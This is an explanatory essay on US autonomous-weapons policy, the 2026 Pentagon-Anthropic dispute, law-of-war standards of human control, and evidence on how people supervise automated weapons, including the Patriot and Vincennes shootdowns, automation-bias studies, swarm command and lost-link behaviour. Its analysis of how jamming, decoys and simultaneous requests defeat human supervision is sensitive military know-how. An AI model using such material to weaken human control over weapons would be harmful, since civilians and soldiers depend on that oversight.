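All three exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people. An autonomous weapon meant to select people therefore needs the senior review unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives it, but the directive does not prohibit such a weapon.

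An exemption removes only the senior review. Phalanx still has to meet the requirements on judgment, displays and testing, and it goes through the ordinary process for buying weapons.

Any of the four officials involved can ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver in a case of "urgent military need". The directive does not define the phrase or set an expiry date for a waiver. A waiver removes the need for a review, but the weapon must still meet the design requirements and comply with the law of war. Congress has since required the department to notify it of any waiver and to report to the defence committees each year, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed any such weapons, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the reviews are.

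### No general requirement for a human in the loop

US policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every attack, although many people believe it does one or the other. When the current version of the directive came out, Breaking Defense (2023) quoted a Pentagon official as saying that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The policy also provides for a review of autonomous weapons, which would make little sense if it banned them.

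The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) states that the requirement for human judgment does not mean that a human must be in the loop. The judgment may be about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than about each target.

The confusion is understandable, partly because companies often advertise that an operator makes the final decision. That may be true of their products without being a legal requirement. The government also promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop, but only for decisions on using nuclear weapons.

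### The overdue revision

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on June 5, 2026. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War (the administration's secondary title for the defence secretary) to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. As of December 5, 2026, the January 2023 text was still the latest public version.

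The Pentagon may have finished revising the directive without publishing the new version. It must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but that notice need not be public. Meanwhile, it is reorganising its drone forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of November 30 calls for a new command to begin operating by October 1, 2027, and for officials to propose its first permanent commander by January 7. None of the reported deadlines concerns the directive.

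The memorandum indicates that a revision must require AI systems to be robust and controllable. It defines robust systems as those that maintain their performance even outside their intended conditions. Controllable systems are those that people can monitor and correct "as needed". A munition that keeps operating while jammed may meet the definition of robustness but cannot be monitored, and the memorandum does not explain which requirement should take priority.

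Michael Horowitz, who used to run the Pentagon office that receives requests for the senior review, expected an update and thinks it could make the directive easier for the public to understand. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he and Nguyen find more continuity than change in the memorandum as a whole, but note that the new directive's substance is unknown. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a broader change, in which the definition would treat the whole chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system, including programs that find and rank targets for separate weapons to strike.

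Congress may also act. In June, the House Armed Services Committee approved a version of the annual defence bill that would have the Pentagon update the directive while considering many of the issues in a more detailed Senate bill, according to the Arms Control Association. If Congress wrote the directive's requirements into law, the Pentagon could not drop them on its own.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

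In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, fell out over who should decide whether an AI model can be used in an autonomous weapon. Anthropic had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, as had Google, OpenAI and xAI.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept that language.

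Anthropic refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called partially autonomous weapons vital and wrote that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But he objected that current frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and would put both American troops and civilians at risk. He added that the company had offered to work with the department to improve reliability, but the department had not accepted.

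The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that Anthropic had asked how the department was using Claude, which made officials worry that the company might disapprove of some operations and try to restrict them. A commander who depends on a model needs to know that its maker will not withdraw it during a war. Defenders of the Pentagon's position can also point out that the armed forces already review autonomous weapons, and that they answer to elected leaders, not to owners as a company does.

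On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then had the company designated a supply-chain risk, and the Department of War ordered its products removed within 180 days. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called the designation legally unsound and said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts.

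Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk of the kind the law covers. Anthropic disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

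The ruling was about procurement, so it does not settle whether frontier models are fit for autonomous weapons. The department was not publicly known to be using any in that role. Robots that combine vision and language can fail after small changes to a scene, which gives some support to Amodei's caution. This evidence is much less relevant to a narrow system such as Phalanx, which worked for decades without a frontier model. A person could also accept that the models are unreliable and still think that the government, not the supplier, should make the decision.

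"All lawful uses" covers more than "all uses the directive allows". Because the directive is only a policy, a future version could drop the senior review without making unreviewed weapons unlawful. A contract limit like Anthropic's would still apply after such a change, which is partly why it matters to both sides.

NSPM-11 adopted the Pentagon's position on control. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that forces depend on. This restriction does not apply to an operator's own stop command. NSPM-11 also directs agencies, with limited exceptions, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

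### What the law of war asks of commanders

The law of war applies to all weapons. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts many of its rules as customary law. The rules bind people, not machines, so an officer cannot pass the duty to follow them to a weapon.

**Distinction** means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Attacking civilians, or soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, is unlawful. The person who launches a munition needs good grounds to expect that it will tell these groups apart where it will operate. A weapon that recognises a radar's signal may satisfy the rule in open desert, but one that looks for "a person carrying something long" in a town probably would not.

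**Proportionality** prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. No formula exists for this comparison. A commander might accept some risk to a nearby farmhouse to destroy a radar that protects a whole front, but not to destroy an empty truck. Today's recognition software can estimate whether an object is a truck, but the value of destroying it depends on the wider battle.

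Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must take **precautions**. They must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must give an effective warning when an attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

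The duty to cancel is the hardest to reconcile with a lost link. Suppose a commander launches a munition at dawn to search an empty valley for radars, and a school bus crosses the valley every morning at eight. If jamming cuts the link at half past seven, nobody can call the munition back when the bus appears. The law requires people to do what is feasible, so failing to get an order through jamming may not be a violation in itself. But a commander who expected the jamming should have considered it before launch, and could have set the mission to end at half past seven or chosen another weapon.

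Lawyers also disagree about what counts as the attack when a munition searches for targets itself. If the launch is the attack, the commander can assess proportionality once for the whole flight. If each strike is an attack, somebody may have to assess proportionality for targets that nobody has yet identified. The longer the flight and the larger the search area, the harder it is to defend a single assessment at launch.

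Article 36 of the protocol also requires states to examine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The directive's legal reviews serve a similar purpose. None of these rules mentions a human in the loop, and some people want new international rules that state more plainly how much human control the law requires.

### Other standards of human control

The British campaign group Article 36, named after that provision, introduced "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The group says users need predictable technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, and the ability to intervene in time. It also says someone must be accountable. A person who presses "approve" without knowing what is on the screen does not have meaningful control, even though a human is formally in the loop.

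Supporters disagree about how strict the standard should be. On a strict reading, a person must be able to stop the weapon until it strikes, or until very shortly before. On a looser one, tight limits on targets, time and area can make up for a lack of contact with the weapon. The looser reading is close to the American position, although it would require specific limits where the directive refers to the commander's intentions.

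The Australian researcher Kate Devitt proposed "meaningful human command" in 2023, partly because some operations move too fast for anyone to supervise and others last too long for anyone to stay alert. Her model is the medical advance directive, in which patients state how doctors should treat them if they lose the ability to decide. A commander would similarly record in advance what an autonomous system may do in specified circumstances, and would be responsible for those instructions. This could work even during jamming because the commander has already made the decision. But as with a patient's directive, events may not match anything the commander foresaw.

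British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence stated this position in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), and its directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), sets out how defence organisations are to apply the policy. Involvement can mean supervising the system in real time or setting its limits beforehand. The ministry gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences may have to fire faster than a person can react. Britain rejects weapons that would operate without such involvement, and the American directive would probably not allow them either.

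The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, took a firmer position in 2021. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and all autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or radars, and only in places without civilians. It would also limit the duration, area and scale of their use, and require people to supervise them effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

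### One munition under five standards

The differences between the standards are clearest when all of them are applied to one weapon, such as a loitering munition that can either attack a target its operator has picked or search for targets itself. The table gives the most natural reading of each standard for this weapon, though a government's lawyers might argue for another. The law of war also applies in every case.

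| Standard | Operator picks a radar and the link fails in the final seconds | Munition picks a radar in an empty valley while the operator watches | The same, but jamming has cut the link | Munition picks soldiers by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | Allowed | Allowed after senior review or a waiver | Allowed after senior review or a waiver, within the set time and area | Not banned, but needs senior review or a waiver |
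| Meaningful human control, strict reading | Usually allowed, as with a guided missile | Allowed if the operator understands the situation and can stop it | Must break off | Most campaigners would ban it |
| Meaningful human command | Allowed | Allowed if the commander's instructions cover it | Allowed if the instructions also cover jamming | Depends on the instructions |
| British policy | Allowed | Allowed with suitable supervision or limits | May be allowed if the limits set beforehand are tight enough | Not expressly banned |
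| Red Cross | Outside its proposed rules, because a person chose the target | Allowed within its limits | Should break off, because nobody can intervene | Banned |

The first column describes the attack, not the approval of the weapon, because a munition with both modes still needs senior review in the United States.

The five standards mostly agree when an operator chooses the target. They nearly agree when an operator can watch and intervene, although the operator may not notice a mistake in time. The standards disagree most when the link is jammed, because only the strict reading of meaningful human control and the Red Cross position would require the munition to break off its attack.

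If the valley were a town, several answers would change. The Red Cross would rule out the autonomous attacks because civilians would be present. The American and British standards would require more human judgment or involvement, but neither specifies how much.

### The Geneva decision

Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A formal group of experts took over the work in 2017. Decisions require consensus, so a single state can block them.

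About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a preemptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States does not support one. It argues that automated target identification and selection can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. In 2023, it issued a non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. The service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that a state can oppose a ban and still favour other limits.

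In September 2026, opposition from the United States and Russia put agreement on international rules in doubt, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). Governments still agreed on November 21 to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text. The governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

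The decision therefore starts a negotiation and does not yet restrict any weapon. If consensus fails, supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. A text agreed in Geneva might be weaker, but it might cover the armies that own the weapons, which a stricter treaty might not.

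### Are flexible standards empty?

Critics object that "appropriate" human judgment can mean whatever the Pentagon wants. In a 2018 paper, the US government called the word flexible and wrote that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions within one weapon. The Pentagon builds the weapon, decides what is appropriate, conducts the review and can waive it. "Context-appropriate" involvement has much the same weakness. A standard that no weapon could fail would add nothing to the law of war.

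The usual reply is that a fixed rule would suit only a few weapons. Requiring a person to approve each shot would be reasonable for a drone circling a slow convoy, but it could get a ship's crew killed if several missiles arrived within seconds. For a missile that flies for an hour to a fixed bunker, approval at launch may be enough. A fixed rule can also be undemanding. An operator with two seconds to approve each of 30 targets is in the loop but exercises very little judgment.

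The reply is right that no single rule suits every weapon, but that does not justify leaving everything flexible. The Red Cross proposal sets different limits for different targets and places, and would still allow Phalanx to shoot down missiles at sea. The American directive also has some firm requirements. A munition that cannot stay within its area, or a display that trained operators cannot understand, fails them however anyone interprets "appropriate".

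The critics' case is strongest on lost communications, where the directive gives designers and commanders the most discretion. A more specific rule could require the developer to state what the weapon does when its link fails, and the commander to accept that behaviour before each mission. It would not have to require every weapon to stop. Senior reviewers may already require something like this in practice, but the department does not publish their decisions, and exempt weapons do not go through the review.

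## How well people supervise military robots

Every standard for human control assumes that somebody can notice when a weapon is about to make a mistake. To do that, a supervisor needs:

- information about the target that does not depend on the machine's own classification
- enough time to check it
- an understanding of the machine's limits, especially the situations that confuse it
- the authority to refuse, with no penalty for hesitating
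- a stop command that reaches the weapon before impact

If one of these is missing, the others can be useless. An operator who has a stop button but sees only what the machine reports has no reason to press it. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn warned that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said the person who approves a strike often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software's recommendation (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

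Some of the most detailed evidence comes from air defence, where armed forces have used highly automated weapons for decades and have published findings on their worst mistakes. These systems predate modern AI, but their supervisors had much the same job as people who supervise military robots today.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies the objects its radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where the computer is more likely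 to misclassify an object.

Early on March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the sequence of events:

1. The Tornado began its descent, and its flight path now matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars.
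2. The crew's screen displayed the symbol for such a missile, coming straight at them.
3. The crew sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. They got no reply.
4. They had about one minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen.

The battery's crew had almost no independent information. The computer had already counted the missing reply to the query as evidence of a hostile missile, so the query did not give the crew a second check. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could send encrypted queries but had not loaded the codes for the simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could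 not see the wider picture of the airspace.

The crew also had little reason to doubt the symbol. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, without focusing on false alarms. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The British board thought they should have been based on what Iraq was known to have. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement.

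On April 2, Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot in an F/A-18 near Karbala. There are two accounts of how this happened. In Central Command's, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. Each report made people at the other sites more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch.

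Hawley describes a failed safeguard. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the system fired. The interceptor flew towards the false track, and its seeker found the F/A-18.

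The two accounts differ on whether the radar misidentified the jet as a missile or displayed a nonexistent track near it, and on whether anyone meant to fire. In both accounts, the people in charge believed a false track.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Patriot engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, which is roughly one per 20,500 flights but 18% of its 11 engagements. As with decoys, a low error rate produces a large share of false targets when real ones are scarce. The board judged the missile defence a substantial success, with eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. It still called for more operator oversight and control, because the largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks better than skies with many friendly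 aircraft.

Long quiet periods make supervision harder. Hawley quotes a general who asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley believes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its formal mode.

### The USS Vincennes

Fifteen years before the Patriot crews trusted a false classification, the crew of an American cruiser shot down an airliner despite having accurate radar data. On July 3, 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with recordings from the ship's Aegis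 combat system.

| Time (GMT) | What the recordings and flight data show | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | The airliner takes off and appears on radar 47 nautical miles away | They start to track it |
| 06:50 | It is sending a civilian transponder code | An operator briefly picks up a military code and announces an F-14 fighter |
| 06:52 | It climbs through 10,000 feet, 20 miles away | The captain, who had planned to fire at this distance, waits |
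| After 06:53:45 | It is still climbing, less than 15 miles away | An operator reports that it is descending |
| 06:54:05 | It is above 12,000 feet and climbing | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | It is at 13,500 feet, 8 miles away | The ship's missiles hit it |

About 290 people died. The military code may have come from another aircraft on the ground, because the operator had pointed the code reader at the airport and it did not follow the airliner automatically.

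The operator reported that the aircraft was descending, although his console would have shown a steady climb. Medical specialists who advised the investigation suggested "scenario fulfillment" as the explanation, in which a person who expects an attack rejects data that do not fit. The captain's air-defence adviser could have checked the altitude on his own console but passed the report on. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. The captain was busy with the gunboats and looking at large screens that could not show altitude in real time. Once the aircraft was within ten miles, he had less than a minute to decide.

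The investigation's reviewers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. The general who led Central Command thought it might have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it was unlikely to have determined the captain's decision, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield and had not answered warnings. Both considered the decision reasonable given what the captain knew.

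Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the computer had merged two track numbers for the airliner and given the spare one, 4474, to a US Navy jet. The captain asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. It is therefore also a little too simple to say that the crew misread correct data.

The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner because it was climbing steadily and he saw no radar signals from a fighter. But he assumed that the Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had better information, so he kept his assessment to himself.

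### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. It can lead to errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, or errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust.

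Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy by their wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden.

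In most rounds, participants then received a second opinion and could change their answer. The experiment varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested, and whether its advice was right. People changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested. Reliance on the AI also followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident.

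*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 repeat of the experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compares the cadets with participants from the first survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
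| Easy rounds with AI advice in which they switched to a wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Easy rounds with AI advice counted as rejecting correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The fourth row is the most useful for judging a supervisor, because it covers only the rounds in which the AI was wrong. In those rounds, the cadets made fewer than half as many errors as the civilians, but still followed bad advice about one time in 12. The civilians were barely better than chance during practice, so they had less reason to trust their own judgment. The gap between cadets and civilians remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI.

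Kahn and colleagues conclude from the last row that cadets are as reluctant as civilians to accept good advice. This conclusion is doubtful because the study seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. With five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, 236 cadets would produce about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, close to the 516 the study counts. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer may therefore have counted as rejecting correct advice.

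The study also cites the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis. But according to the 1988 investigation, Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. It supplied accurate positions and altitudes, which people had to interpret.

The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit and were in no danger. They took the survey three years after the civilians, by which time chatbots had become common. The experiment also tested only errors of commission, which are most relevant to a human in the loop who approves attacks. A human on the loop who watches a weapon work correctly for weeks is at least as likely to fail by doing nothing.

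Studies outside the armed forces give mixed results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when specialists did tasks close to their real work. That is encouraging for trained crews, but a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people make more errors from automation bias when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A more reliable weapon can therefore make its supervisor less likely to catch its remaining errors.

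### How many robots one person can supervise

The experiments gave each participant one decision at a time. Armed forces want one operator to handle several robots, and a common estimate of how many is the fan-out:

Fan-out = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to check it and give it new instructions. If these are 60 and 15 seconds, the fan-out, or the number of robots one operator can handle, is 60 / 15 + 1 = 5. While one robot works alone for 60 seconds, the operator spends 15 seconds on each of the other four, then returns to the first when it needs attention.

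This leaves the operator no spare time and assumes that the robots ask for help in perfect rotation, which real robots do not do. The table shows the effect of different arrival patterns when the average times stay the same. The random cases assume, as is standard in queueing theory, that both times are exponentially distributed with those averages.

| Situation | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
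|---|---|---|
| Five robots in perfect rotation | None | 0 seconds |
| Five robots, random requests | 69% | 19 seconds |
| Three robots, random requests | 38% | 7 seconds |
| Five robots ask at once | 80% | 30 seconds |

In the last case, the fifth robot waits a minute. If each robot needs an answer within 30 seconds, the operator can answer only two of the five in time. Requests that arrive at random times cause long waits even though the operator is idle about a fifth of the time. An observer who saw that idle time might wrongly conclude that the operator could take on more robots.

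Simultaneous requests would be rare in a warehouse, but an enemy can cause them with a jammer or a volley of decoys that affects every robot in the area at once. Such an attack also changes the times in the formula. If the robots can manage alone for only 20 seconds and each problem takes 30 seconds to sort out, the fan-out falls to 1.7, so in practice one operator can supervise only one robot. A fan-out measured on a quiet test range is therefore a poor guide to staffing in combat.

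The formula also leaves out the time an operator needs to remember what each robot was doing, and it does not measure the quality of the decisions.

### Commanding a swarm

One way around the limit is to command the group as a whole. DARPA's OFFSET programme, which ended in 2021, developed swarms of small air and ground robots to help infantry in cities, with a goal of up to 250 machines. In *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), the operator commands the robots by drawing on a touchscreen where they should concentrate, which takes about as long for 100 robots as for ten. Software turns the drawing into a target distribution and sends it to every rover. The operator then watches the rovers' positions and progress plots, and redraws if necessary.

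Drawing on a screen works well for directing movement, where it rarely matters which rover covers which street. But each possible target needs its own check. If ten robots each find one, the operator cannot establish by drawing on a screen whether all ten targets are military.

When one person is said to have controlled a swarm, a larger crew may have been involved. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how one OFFSET team divided the work over five large field experiments. The swarm commander set objectives and adjusted the plan but left direct command of the robots to a swarm operator. A third person monitored the robots' health, and an operations officer and support staff worked in the field.

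Researchers at Oregon State University, led by Julie Adams, used physiological sensors to estimate the workload of swarm commanders in OFFSET's final exercise. They concluded that one person could supervise more than 100 robots. The commanders' estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and they still completed their missions. This is good evidence that a person can direct a large swarm, but weaker evidence that the person would catch a wrongful attack, because the Patriot crew had only one minute and these overloads lasted longer than that.

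In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) favour meaningful human command over direct control as each soldier takes charge of more robots. They point out that combat adds injuries, stress, poor communication links and the possible death of the team's leader, so results from calmer settings may not transfer. Giving robots only a goal and limits requires less of the commander's attention, but it also gives the commander fewer chances to notice that a robot has chosen the wrong target.

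### How well the remedies work

After the Patriot shootdowns, Army researchers recommended more effective operator control and more expert crews, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. The Army added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that courses were not much longer and that soldiers still left these jobs before they were truly proficient. Similar mistakes kept happening in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

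He recommends that crews practice on hard cases to learn when to trust the system and when not to. The West Point results are consistent with that advice but do not prove it, because the cadets differed from the civilians in many ways besides training. A better test would randomly assign some crews to extra practice with false alarms, then compare their errors with those of the other crews.

Displays can help if they put the most important fact where the decision-maker is looking. After the Vincennes disaster, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended examining ways to show on the ship's large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Displaying uncertainty effectively is harder. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparable civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Some users will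 therefore ignore a warning that a system is unproven.

A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs prompt people to verify the machine's output. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. On the night the Tornado was lost, a message such as "classified by descent path and missing reply; simple codes not loaded" might have been more useful than a confidence score, because it would have shown the crew what they had not checked.

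A second reviewer helps only if the two people can make different mistakes. In Central Command's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, two batteries and a command centre reinforced one another's error. The captain of the Sides had his own radar and reached a different conclusion, but nobody had asked for his assessment.

Slower approval would probably have saved the Tornado, but it did not save the F/A-18, because the delay depended on an officer knowing that "ready" meant "fire". The Air Force then required Patriot batteries to get its specific permission before firing. They did not fire again in that war, but Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles that they needed to stop, so the rule was never tested in the situation where it would be dangerous. Hawley thinks that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a procedure, and that operators who intervene too much during a mass attack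 could be overwhelmed.

Even when a crew can wait, the delay helps only if it brings in new information. If they spend another minute looking at the same symbol, they may only become more certain that it is correct.

### Human judgment under fire

Many people want a human to make the final decision because they believe human judgment prevents wrongful killing. Ramos (2026) makes this case from his own mistake in *We Shot the Wrong People*, published in October by West Point's Modern War Institute. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire at what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

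Ramos still thinks letting machines make such decisions would be a mistake. He argues that software compares pixels with statistical patterns, while a soldier infers intent from context. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. He also thinks AI that combined sensor data and flagged contradictions might have helped him in 2009, as long as it only informed the decision.

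One reply is that Ramos was skilled and well supported and still got it wrong. Heller (2023), a legal scholar, objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and reasons well. Ramos was exhausted and under attack, and his sources all supported the same conclusion, much as the reports did on the Vincennes. In answer to Heller, Bo (2025) disputes the opposite idealisation, that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people, and argues that the "humans versus machines" comparison is itself flawed.

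A machine would not necessarily do better in Ramos's position, though Heller is right that a human decision is no guarantee. Software can also misread a cluttered mountainside, and a fleet with identical software may repeat one error everywhere, whereas platoon leaders differ from one another. The experiments do not show whether people or machines decide better, because they measured how people respond to advice and did not compare them with an AI that decided alone. People have also prevented mistakes or come close to doing so. The captain of the Vincennes held his fire at 20 miles, partly because he saw no sign of a fighter's radar, and the captain of the Sides identified the airliner correctly.

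Ramos also told his commander immediately that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. A machine cannot accept responsibility in that way, which is a reason to want a person in charge even where that person prevents few errors. But it is fair to hold someone responsible only if they had a real chance to decide otherwise. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not stopped the engagement. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command eventually announced that nobody would be disciplined.

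## Setting limits in advance for when no operator can be reached

Even a well-trained operator with good information cannot influence a robot that no longer receives messages. The current US directive largely leaves it to designers and commanders to decide beforehand what the robot will do when it loses contact.

### Detecting a lost link

A robot must infer from missing messages that it has lost its operator. One common method uses a heartbeat, a short message that the ground station sends at regular intervals. If a set number in a row fail to arrive, the robot treats the link as lost and starts the behaviour its crew chose for that event.

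Suppose the ground station sends one heartbeat a second, and ordinary interference has a 20% chance of blocking each one. If the robot treats the link as lost after five missed heartbeats in a row, about one 20-minute flight in four will have a false alarm. If it waits for ten, only about one in 10,000 will. But a munition flying at 40 metres per second covers 400 metres in those ten seconds. If jamming starts when the munition is closer than that to its target, it will hit before a rule to abort on a lost link takes effect.

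Real outages also come in clusters, because a hill blocks many messages in a row, so false alarms would be more common than these figures suggest.

### Five lost-link rules

| Rule | Mission success | Human judgment | The enemy's incentive to jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The mission fails unless the link recovers on the way, but the army keeps the robot | No strike happens without a person | High. The enemy may also follow the robot back to its crew |
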